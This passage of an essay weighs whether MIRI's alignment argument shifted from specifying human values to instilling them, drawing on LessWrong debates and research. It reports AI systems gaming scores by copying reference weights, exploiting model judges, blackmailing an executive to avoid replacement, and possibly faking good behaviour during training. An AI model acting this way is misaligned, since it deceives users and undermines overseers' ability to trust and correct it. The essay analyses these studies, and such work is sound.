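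The telephone comparison does refute the idea that the shortness of the instruction is an achievement in itself. Speed and scale are a fair answer to Bensinger's question, though they don't make the grades more accurate. The reply about shared concepts is more promising, but it depends on what is inside the model, and Barnett's evidence covers only the model's outputs.

### A simulator with no concept of value

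John Wentworth described to Barnett an imaginary machine that answers moral questions as well as GPT-4 but is no help with alignment. It has unlimited computing power and simulates the whole universe at the level of basic physics, from an enormous number of possible starting conditions. It gives more weight to the simulations that fit the data it receives, then uses the weighted simulations to predict what data will come next. If it is given a lot of human writing followed by a moral dilemma, it will continue the text much as a person would.

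Suppose the engineers want to make human values this machine's goal. When they look inside it, they find a simulation of particles. If they ask about the household robot, the machine correctly predicts that the owner will be upset about her jigsaw, but it does this by simulating every atom of her brain, without using a concept of what she values. To find her values in the simulation, the engineers would have to solve the same problem as if they were examining the atoms of her actual brain.

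Wentworth argued that an aligned mind needs a usable concept of human values and a search aimed at that concept. His machine has neither, yet it behaves like GPT-4, so he concluded that GPT-4's good answers are almost no evidence about the hard part. He did think that if people could run such a simulator freely, they might simulate a long period of human reflection and act on the result, but he didn't think GPT-4 could do that.

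The example shows that good answers don't guarantee a usable concept, but not that GPT-4 lacks one. Wentworth's machine can do without concepts only because it has unlimited computing power. A real network has far too little to simulate atoms, so it must use shortcuts, and a shortcut for predicting people could well resemble the concept of "what she would mind". Wentworth agreed that evidence from inside a model would be relevant, and mentioned experiments in which Alex Turner redirected a maze-solving network by altering its internals. But he thought people with MIRI's views would consider even this weak evidence, because they expect AI systems to change a great deal as they become more capable.

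Barnett could also reply that he doesn't need to find anything inside the grader. On his plan, engineers could use the simulator's answers as a reward just as they would use GPT-4's, and the concept only has to form in the AI they train. Wentworth answers that what people say about morality differs from what they value, and that an AI which optimised hard for their spoken approval would kill us. His toy model doesn't support the second claim, which depends on how much people's answers and values differ when an AI optimises hard for the answers.

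### The number of rival goals

A short pointer to human values is reassuring only if pointers to other goals are longer, as a commenter had argued in reply to Yudkowsky. One reader joked that the code might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good, and that instruction is hardly any longer than one that points to human values. If training favours simple goals, each extra bit in the pointer halves a goal's chances. To use invented numbers, if the pointer to human values takes 400 bits and the pointer to a rival goal takes 390, the rival is 1,024 times as likely. A better world model might shorten the pointers to 40 and 30 bits, but the rival would still be 1,024 times as likely because the difference is still ten bits.

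The number of rival goals matters too. The commenter was most worried about AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue some long-term goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI that reason to behave. Suppose human values need only 30 bits and each rival goal needs 40, so that human values are 1,024 times as likely as any one rival. If a million rivals do equally well in training, together they are still nearly 1,000 times as likely as human values.

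Wentworth's simulator makes one step of this argument look doubtful. The commenter assumed that a better world model makes everything easier to point to, but the simulator has a perfect world model and its owner's values are no easier to find in it. The step seems to require a model that uses roughly human concepts. Observing behaviour won't show how long the pointers really are either, because an AI with human values and an AI pretending to have them would behave alike in training. To tell them apart, somebody would have to look inside the model or find a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions.

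### Is human judgement good enough to optimise?

Barnett asked whether people at MIRI thought that a very moral and intelligent human, given godlike powers, would destroy the world despite the best intentions. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence, or copy researchers' minds onto computers, than build an AI from scratch. Those people wouldn't begin with superhuman moral judgement, so Barnett asked why an AI would need it. One reader answered that the godlike human probably would destroy the world, because a good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and hardly anyone has thought seriously about how to be a good god-emperor. The reader thought Yudkowsky saw enhancement as the least bad option rather than a safe one.

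The theoretical case for a higher standard is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it, a slightly wrong score may correlate with real value across the limited range of outcomes people normally consider. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the correlation may fail. If it fails completely, the highest-scoring outcome is no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

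Carlsmith says this doesn't prove that the score must be exactly right, since somebody still has to explain when and why the connection fails. He adds that people's moral views agree on familiar cases, partly because people shaped them to fit the same intuitions, but lead to very different conclusions when followed to extremes. If every small difference were fatal, he argues, most people given enough power would be as dangerous to one another as a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who doubts that has some reason to doubt the general argument too.

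#### What happens to a score under pressure

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Repeatedly asking people for their real preferences would have been slow and expensive, so they used one reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on labels from the gold standard. Then they optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and used the gold standard to score the results. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

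One method of optimising is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. For this method, the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the highest gold score, and picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than not optimising at all. The proxy would call the winner of the 24 million the best answer yet.

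Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, but only after moving the model further from its starting point. Starting with a larger language model made little difference to the gap between the proxy and gold-standard scores. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given amount of movement, the penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold-standard score.

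A commenter cited the study against Barnett, saying that optimising too hard against a language model's judgement produces gibberish, and that ordinary training already optimises hard enough to do this. The commenter conceded that the same would happen with human judges. The concession matters because Barnett claimed only that models were approaching human judgement, and the study doesn't compare the two. The study's reward models are also old by now, and each proxy was trained on only a limited number of the gold standard's judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this last limitation, treating the amount of preference data as a separate budget that affects how far engineers can safely optimise. On that approach, engineers should be able to optimise harder against a better-informed judge, though still not without limit.

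Later experiments come closer to Barnett's plan because a language model gives the verdicts directly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes models trained on school arithmetic problems, with another model's verdict on each answer as the reward. The judges, which had no worked examples to guide them, were easy to exploit. The wrong answers they accepted were ordinary mistaken solutions, not gibberish or clever attacks on the judge. The researchers could catch the judges' mistakes because arithmetic problems have correct answers, but a moral question may have nothing comparable to check a verdict against.

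Adding a second judge is only a partial safeguard. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and these answers may also fool judges from other model families. Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't remove it.

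Soares therefore had good reason to say that sensible answers to ordinary questions don't make a model's judgements safe to optimise. This weakness already appears in systems far short of superintelligence, so it is a practical as well as a theoretical problem for Barnett's plan. But the weakness is in the scoring, because the models in these experiments did learn to get high grades and the grades were wrong. This evidence suggests that part of the difficulty of specifying values remains even though models can now discuss them sensibly.

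### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that models from several developers had cheated on tasks in software development and AI research (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*). The models exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the set-up, and got impossibly high scores without solving the problem. METR's staff had tried the tasks on people and on AI agents to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult.

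One task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes an existing model, while still producing essentially the same final weights. The scoring code timed the script and compared its weights with a reference copy. A model attempting the task could therefore copy the reference weights and skip the training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR found a cheating rate of almost 100% on this task.

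The models cheated even though they understood what the user wanted. When METR's staff asked them about it, they showed that they knew the user didn't want this behaviour, and they disavowed cheating. METR concluded that they seemed misaligned with the user's goals. In 2013, Bensinger described this pattern, in which an AI can tell you what you meant but does something else. A model's later answers don't prove what guided it at the time, but they do rule out the explanation that it had no way of knowing what the user wanted.

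The copied weights also illustrate a failure to specify. METR's staff wanted a faster script, and the score they wrote and tested still rewarded something they didn't want. The Outcome Pump would have found the same loophole. Unlike the Pump, the model could have explained what was wrong with the solution, but it used it anyway. Either a perfect score or a model that cared what the user meant would have prevented this, so the experiment supports both of the difficulties that Barnett attributes to MIRI's authors.

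Rates of cheating also depend heavily on the details of a test. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios, and the results varied widely with the wording of the prompt. METR's figure of almost 100% comes from one unusually tempting task, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, tested models on a rule that hardly anyone would dispute. Researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then attempted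 it anyway. Direct instructions against such behaviour made it less common but didn't prevent it.

The researchers designed the story so that the model had few other ways to protect itself, and at the time they knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if the model had merely recognised an obvious fiction and played along as a character in a thriller would.

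Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but the results still show that a model trained to behave well can produce the right moral judgement and act against it in the same episode. Knowing what people value therefore doesn't guarantee acting on it, a possibility that was purely theoretical when Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed it.

### Models that do as people ask

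In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do, and much as one would expect in a person. He doesn't claim that this makes AIs smarter than humans easy to align. But he thinks it is usually easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it, so people should be able to tell when a slightly smarter AI is behaving badly and adjust its rewards. Once they have aligned that AI, it can help them align the next. The experiments on judges cast some doubt on this argument, because the systems being trained got better at fooling the judge.

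Anthropic was using something like Barnett's plan before he described it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues wrote a list of principles in plain English. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to the principles, and then choose which of two answers fitted them better. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the final system. The model supplied the judgements about harm, though people still judged which answers were helpful. The resulting system was less harmful than one trained only on human feedback, and it explained its objections instead of just refusing to answer.

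This counts in Barnett's favour. In 2013 Bensinger argued that nobody could simply instruct a young AI to be friendly, because it wouldn't know what the word meant. Bai and colleagues gave a model instructions of roughly that kind, without writing out a utility function, and it understood ordinary English well enough for them to be useful. But Anthropic also used a constitution in training Claude Opus 4, one of the two models that blackmailed most often. Written principles can shape how a model usually behaves and still fail when a scenario puts pressure on it.

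*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about how to interpret the successes of language models. The optimist describes a robot that fetches a sponge by following a language model's plan, and an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft* by asking GPT-4 what to do next. She calls these systems a "statistical mirror of human common sense", nothing like a machine that pursues a random goal with unlimited power. She says that when they stop imitating people, as a model may do when it gets stuck repeating a phrase, they also stop being useful. The pessimist replies that this is why alignment is hard, because good-looking results on familiar inputs don't mean that the system has taken on your preferences.

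METR's report weakens the optimist's argument because it describes a model that departed from what people want without becoming incompetent. The model understood the task well enough to find a shortcut, which was to copy the reference weights.

One commenter, who strongly agreed that the argument had never been about predicting human preferences, took a position that fits both the good behaviour and the bad. The commenter wrote that current models *do* care about our preferences and about their guardrails, but that the problem is to make powerful AIs care *robustly*. An AI that cared robustly wouldn't also care about other things, such as accurate prediction. It would learn the right lesson from its training, not merely how to win human approval. It would keep its values under much greater optimisation pressure, for instance when running for a long time as an independent agent. The commenter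 said they would change their mind if they saw a model that people couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

Without that test, a defender of the position could dismiss any amount of good behaviour by saying that the model wasn't yet powerful enough for that to count as evidence. The position also requires less certainty about what goes on inside a model than the claim that it cares or the claim that it only predicts.

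Another commenter, Max H, doubted that GPT-4 could have anything like human motives. When somebody asks it for the recipe for a dangerous chemical, its first word, "Sorry" or "Here", largely settles whether it will help. It must therefore make the decision in a single pass through the network, which also has to process the question and remain able to write out the recipe. A person might wonder who is asking, think about the consequences, begin an answer and reconsider. Max H thought it misleading to call whatever happens in that single pass a motivational system. The argument applies less well to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because they can reconsider. People can also read at least some of that reasoning, which is how Anthropic's researchers saw models call blackmail unethical before attempting it.

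## Whether the emphasis has moved from specifying values to instilling them

Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 about a man who states a wish badly, and in 2025 he and Soares published a book about companies that can't make an AI want what they intend. If there was *no change*, MIRI's writers always thought values were harder to instil than to specify, and only the wording varies. If there was a *shift of emphasis*, they always believed this but used to spend more time on specification. If there was a *retreat*, they once considered specification a main difficulty and stopped saying so when language models turned out to be good at moral questions.

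These hypotheses predict different textual records. If nothing changed, texts from before GPT-3 (2020) should already treat instilling values as the larger problem, to about the same degree as texts do now. If only the emphasis shifted, the early texts may discuss specification at length but should never rank it first, and the shift should follow changes in the writers' audience or in how people build AI. If there was a retreat, an early text should call specification, in Barnett's sense of producing a usable function, a main difficulty, and the position should have changed after the models arrived. Changing one's mind because of GPT-4 would be wrong only if one denied having done so.

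Barnett made up the split of 99% for aiming an AI and 1% for choosing the target. It comes from the "very rough caricature" that opens *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which he offered to replace with real quotations if MIRI's authors found it unfair. Soares guessed that aiming was at least 80% of the problem. If GPT-4 had solved half of the problem of choosing a target, that would be half a percent of the whole problem under the caricature, but up to 10% under Soares's guess. Treating the caricature as MIRI's stated view makes MIRI's authors look more dismissive of specification than they were, and so makes the change in emphasis look larger.

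### Diamonds in the mid-2010s

Bensinger said in 2023 that MIRI had used "value specification" since 2014 to mean the part of alignment that would remain once people could make an AI maximise diamonds. Documents from the period mostly support his account. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers to improve it. They describe the first task as finding a design that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", which is close to what Bensinger meant by making an AI maximise diamonds.

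The wording of *What technical problems is MIRI working on?*, an FAQ about the same programme, matches Bensinger's later account even more closely. After discussing how a machine would identify diamonds if its model of physics changed, the FAQ introduces value specification as a separate question: once we know how to design a system that promotes a goal, how do we make sure that the goal is what we want? The FAQ is undated, so it can't establish when MIRI began to use the term this way.

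Other uses of the term fit Barnett's view better. When Taylor et al. defined it in 2016, they didn't assume that the diamond problem had already been solved. In an earlier version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein called the section on values "The Value Learning Problem", but they later renamed it "Value Specification". So MIRI's vocabulary was moving towards specification in these years, which counts against the idea of a steady drift away from it.

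The agenda covers six research topics. Four are about designing reliable agents, one is about agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and one is about values. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that people could make progress on right away, that few others were studying, that were specific to alignment, and that people couldn't safely delegate to machines, so the list isn't a ranking by importance. They call a solution to value learning "vital", and admit that a more intuitive list might give it more emphasis. Bensinger's "smallish but nontrivial" is less emphatic but compatible, since a small part of a problem can still be vital. However, someone who read only the agenda wouldn't have guessed that Soares and Fallenstein thought this part was small.

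By April 2015, eight years before GPT-4, Yudkowsky already thought that much of alignment would remain unsolved even for a goal that takes a line or two to describe. The best evidence is *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), in which he asks for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because physics makes it clear what counts as diamond, so the problem doesn't involve the complexity of human values. He still called it difficult and far-reaching.

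But he asks researchers to "specify" this formula. Here the word covers the whole agent, including its goal and whatever makes it pursue that goal. Counting how often MIRI's writers used "specify" in different years would therefore reveal very little about which problem they had in mind.

In the same year, Yudkowsky wrote about the "value loading problem" for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He appealed to Hume's law, that facts alone don't tell you what ought to be, to argue that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent a machine from producing a result nobody wanted. He thought the problem was solvable but technically difficult, and that people might have to get it right the first time they built something smarter than themselves. This was the familiar distinction between intelligence and goals, and he didn't treat loading a value as harder than describing one.

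Sotala (2015), who had been on MIRI's side, openly backs down in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, which takes up the dispute about Loosemore's AI nanny. He thinks most people would accept that an AI could harm us through indifference, as builders destroy animals' habitats without hating the animals, and that the real disagreement is about how difficult it is to give an AI goals that avoid this. He says that he and MIRI had advocated a very strong claim of difficulty, and he retreats to a weaker one. He did so in October 2015, so the success of language models can't have been the reason.

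### Statements since 2022

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", his list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, in June 2022. He argues there that training an AI on an exact objective doesn't produce an AI that wants to achieve that objective. He also says nobody knows how to use training to make a system care about particular things in the outside world. Both are difficulties with instilling values, and he gives them a lot of space.

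He still thought complexity was a problem, though. In number 24 on the list, he says that a first attempt can't produce an AI that wants what humanity really wants, because human values are too complicated to teach, let alone write by hand. This goes further than Barnett's view that complexity only shows that an AI has to learn our values. It's also hard to classify, because teaching could fail if the lessons are wrong or if the AI learns the values without adopting them, and number 24 seems to include both. GPT-4 is some evidence against the first kind of failure but hardly any against the second.

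Soares's best-known statement is *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, which he posted under his username on 30 January 2023 (So8res, 2023). MIRI republished it three days later as *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023). Soares says he has "long said" that most of alignment is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than working out what to point it at. He posted this six weeks before GPT-4 came out and before Barnett's October post, so he can't have been making excuses for GPT-4 or answering Barnett. However, ChatGPT had been out for two months, so the timing doesn't rule out influence from language models.

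The post mostly corrects readers who thought he expected any practical AI to have a tidy "goal slot", so that the challenge was to get your own objective into it. He expects the first minds people make to be, by default, a "spaghetti-code mess" with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. What such a mind ends up doing depends on how it reflects on and resolves its conflicting tendencies. Building a mind with anything like a stable goal slot would take a mastery of cognition that he thinks engineers are very unlikely to achieve unless they restrict themselves to designs they can understand and aim.

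He thinks a full superintelligence will have resolved its internal conflicts and will behave as if it had a single goal, but by then it won't let anyone change that goal. PabloAMC, a reader of the post, wondered why it would settle on a single goal, since humans are the only general intelligence we know and they seem to remain uncertain about their goals.

Two earlier MIRI accounts assumed that an AI's objective would be separate from the rest of the machine. In 2013 Yudkowsky worried that an AI might lose its programmers' goals while rewriting itself, and in 2017 Soares described a search that engineers had to connect properly to the AI's objective. In 2023 Soares doubted that the machine would have a separate objective. So the emphasis has not moved, in that he still considered the same problem larger, but the problem itself has changed. Soares also broadened the purpose of the diamond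 maximiser problem. In 2015 the task was to write a formula. In 2023 he described the problem as one attempt to direct researchers' attention to the challenge of organising a mind cleanly around a goal, and complained that people kept answering it with training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some situations.

Even people on the same side describe this problem differently. In the exchange with Barnett, one participant told a sceptic that the diamond problem involves getting specific content into the AI's goals (diamonds rather than some random structure) as well as building a stable maximiser. If defenders of MIRI's view can vary this much within a year, small differences in wording between 2015 and 2023 don't establish that anyone changed their mind.

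In October 2024 Yudkowsky answered the question he had left open in *Magical Categories*. He imagined a black box that perfectly evaluates whatever people need to get inside an AI, and said that it might simplify some approaches to alignment, but that they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI point at anything. The *motivation only* reading requires this claim, that the main difficulty would remain even with a perfect function. But he made it seventeen years after the essay about wishes, during an argument about that essay, so it is much better evidence of what he thinks now than of what he thought then.

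In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for readers who know nothing about the subject. They explain that engineers grow modern AIs rather than designing them, and that you don't get what you train for. For example, evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. This example shows the difficulty of instilling a goal, whereas their talks in 2016 and 2017 began with a badly specified goal, the one Mickey Mouse gives his broom. Since the talks and the book both introduced the problem, the difference is good evidence that the emphasis moved.

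Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares have also turned to the question of instilling values. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that AIs with alien motivations might be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but it agrees with them that having to try it with AIs smarter than people is alarming.

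### Other reasons for a shift

The most obvious reason for the shift is that engineers stopped expecting to write an AI's goals by hand, so knowing what to write no longer looked like the main obstacle. An author whose beliefs about human values never changed would still write more about instilling those values once neural networks became the main way to build AI.

The new terms of 2019 also made it easier to talk about an AI whose goals differ from its training objective. In Barnett's caricature, MIRI's people say they "always" thought inner alignment was the hard part, though nobody could have used those words before 2019. In the October 2024 exchange, Yudkowsky himself said that someone else had invented the distinction between inner and outer alignment years after his essay, and that he didn't see it as a clean division. Barnett answered that he was using "outer alignment" only to describe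 a problem that the essay plainly portrays. That is fair, but Yudkowsky is right that the label brings in later ideas, such as a training objective, which the Outcome Pump doesn't have.

An earlier change of name also suggests this. MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI", and worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment" instead. According to a later account from MIRI's side, the old name was always meant to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim, but it made the work sound as if it were only about loading values. If that's accurate, people at MIRI thought outsiders misunderstood their priorities well before the debate involved language models.

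Soares's habit of starting newcomers with fragile values explains a lot about the early talks, but it doesn't explain the 2025 book, which begins with a different topic.

One reader of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* had been puzzled since about 2016 by how much attention MIRI gave to examples like the cauldron. The reader thought that problems resembling outer alignment had received an outsized share of attention, though MIRI had worked on both inner and outer alignment for as long as the reader could remember. In a reply, MIRI's side came close to admitting that the emphasis was wrong, though they deny that their belief was. They conceded that "in retrospect" they should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. They had left it out of their introduction to corrigibility because they didn't need it to illustrate the problem or to show where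 they had got stuck.

The timing of the shift can't show whether it also hides a retreat from the original argument. Deep learning produced models that discuss ethics well, and it is also why nobody writes an AI's goals by hand any more. Someone who quietly gave up a failed argument would therefore have started writing about training at about the same time as someone who adapted an old belief to new machines. The trend also extends beyond MIRI. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", getting an AI to do what its makers intend, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes, and counts almost all technical alignment work as aimability.

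### The forecast about language

Barnett guessed that MIRI's authors had expected machines to understand language too late to help with alignment, and he cited the remark about English sentences that Yudkowsky praised in 2010. That remark compares the difficulty of understanding a sentence with the difficulty of controlling the Earth's destiny, but it includes no estimate of how many years will separate the two. Somebody could still call the remark prescient if AI overtakes people within ten years of GPT-4.

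A passage in the research agenda is more telling. In explaining which problems people could leave to machines, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a capable automated engineer could make solid contributions to natural language processing even if its own linguistic abilities were poor at first. They offered this as an illustration, not a forecast, but they still found it natural to imagine a machine that does good AI research before it can read well. Language models developed in the opposite order and could hold a conversation long before they could do research.

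Gallabytes accused Yudkowsky of expecting AIs to grasp human concepts late, and of considering this a major part of the problem. He accepted that Yudkowsky always expected a *superintelligence* to understand everything people do. His dispute was entirely about the weaker machines that come first, and he said AI development had turned out to be much more gradual than Yudkowsky expected.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language so well before it could match people at science in general. But he denied that getting AI to use language well had been a major part of the problem. He was pretty sure that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would master a good deal of language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky wouldn't have said that this solved a major part of alignment. He asked Gallabytes for a concrete way in which AI's language skills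 would leave people better placed if superintelligence were, say, eight years away.

Gallabytes suggested making systems "think out loud" in text that people can read, and told Bensinger to spend five minutes thinking of more ideas. Bensinger appreciated the example and pointed out that MIRI had already started the Visible Thoughts Project, which explored this sort of idea, but he doubted that it solved a major part of anything. Developers have since built many models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, as Anthropic's did in the blackmail experiments. The suggestion has therefore been useful in practice, though it helps people supervise an AI more than it helps them choose or instil its goals.

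Barnett thought the 2010 remark gave Gallabytes's charge "some support" and might explain why Yudkowsky illustrated alignment with a device that throws your mother out of a building. Bensinger replied that a remark can be consistent with a claim without supporting it. He also found it strange to suppose that Yudkowsky and Soares had believed something for years without saying it outright. He said he could vouch for them after working with them for ten years.

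Bensinger is right that the 2010 remark doesn't reveal what Yudkowsky thought about values. But it's too strong to say that the failed forecast has no bearing on the argument, because his own 2013 essay depends on a seed AI that can't yet understand its programmers. GPT-4 largely removes this obstacle, and the argument plays no part in "AGI Ruin" or in Soares's 2023 post. *Retreat* is a fair description on this narrower point, though Bensinger openly said that parts of his essay no longer seemed right to him and that the forecast had been wrong.

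### How other readers judge the record

Readers without a stake in MIRI's reputation disagree too. One commenter in Barnett's thread thought it was obvious in advance that a superintelligence would understand human values, but told Yudkowsky that "it sure sounded like" people would have to specify every little detail of the value function. Another, who strongly agreed that the argument was never about predicting human preferences, had at first thought Barnett's post misrepresented MIRI. The two agree about whether an AI would know human values, but they came away with different impressions of what the old texts had said.

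One reader of the 2024 exchange distinguished Yudkowsky's larger argument in 2007 from whatever version was standard at MIRI in 2016 and 2017, and thought Barnett was criticising only the later version. On this view, Barnett cites the older essays only as indirect evidence, because MIRI's later texts cite them. That seems a fair account of what Barnett was trying to do. If so, Yudkowsky can be right about what he meant in 2007 without refuting Barnett, provided the emphasis on specification grew in between, as the agenda's change of heading suggests it may have.

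Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, published the dialogue "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" two weeks after Barnett's post, and a second, "And All the Shoggoths Merely Players", in February 2024. The dialogues are useful as an outsider's attempt to state both cases well, but they mainly discuss what to expect from AI and don't settle who changed position.

In January 2025, a LessWrong user asked in *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved* whether language models had at least partly solved the problem in Yudkowsky's essay, since they can explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything monstrous. The user admitted that no robot could rescue her as safely as a human firefighter. Both answers were no. JBlack thought current models were probably adequate for problems whose solutions are in their training data, but said the parable was meant for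 superhuman systems that can find solutions far outside human experience.

John Wentworth distinguished answering questions about wishes from carrying them out. He didn't think good answers were enough, because people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be safe to optimise. But he agreed that a language model carrying out a wish handles the hidden complexity when it solves the problem the way a person would, as long as people keep using it that way. If they train models harder to find solutions that work, or combine many of them into larger systems, they have to check again whether the models still solve problems in a human-like way. He imagined models organised like a very large company, in which the department that puts out fires, without the information that the grandmother is indoors, collapses the house because that smothers the flames efficiently.

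Developers were already putting more effort into training models to find solutions that work, and five months later METR reported that several models had cheated on programming tasks. Wentworth's caution looks sensible in hindsight. But his answer also shows that the older reading persisted. Although he defends MIRI's view, he says the unsolved part of the problem is that people's stated judgements are an unsafe target, which is a difficulty of specification. He doesn't say that models know what we want and don't care.

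People have also brought the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* into arguments about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. A March 2026 comment under "Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution" and a May 2026 post called "Constitutional AI Alignment" both link to it. The essay is relevant because a constitution, like a wish, tries to put what someone wants into words. An important difference is that Claude, unlike the essay's Outcome Pump, can read the document and work out what its writers meant. The links alone don't show whether the people who made them were worried about the constitution's wording or about whether Claude would come to care about what it says.
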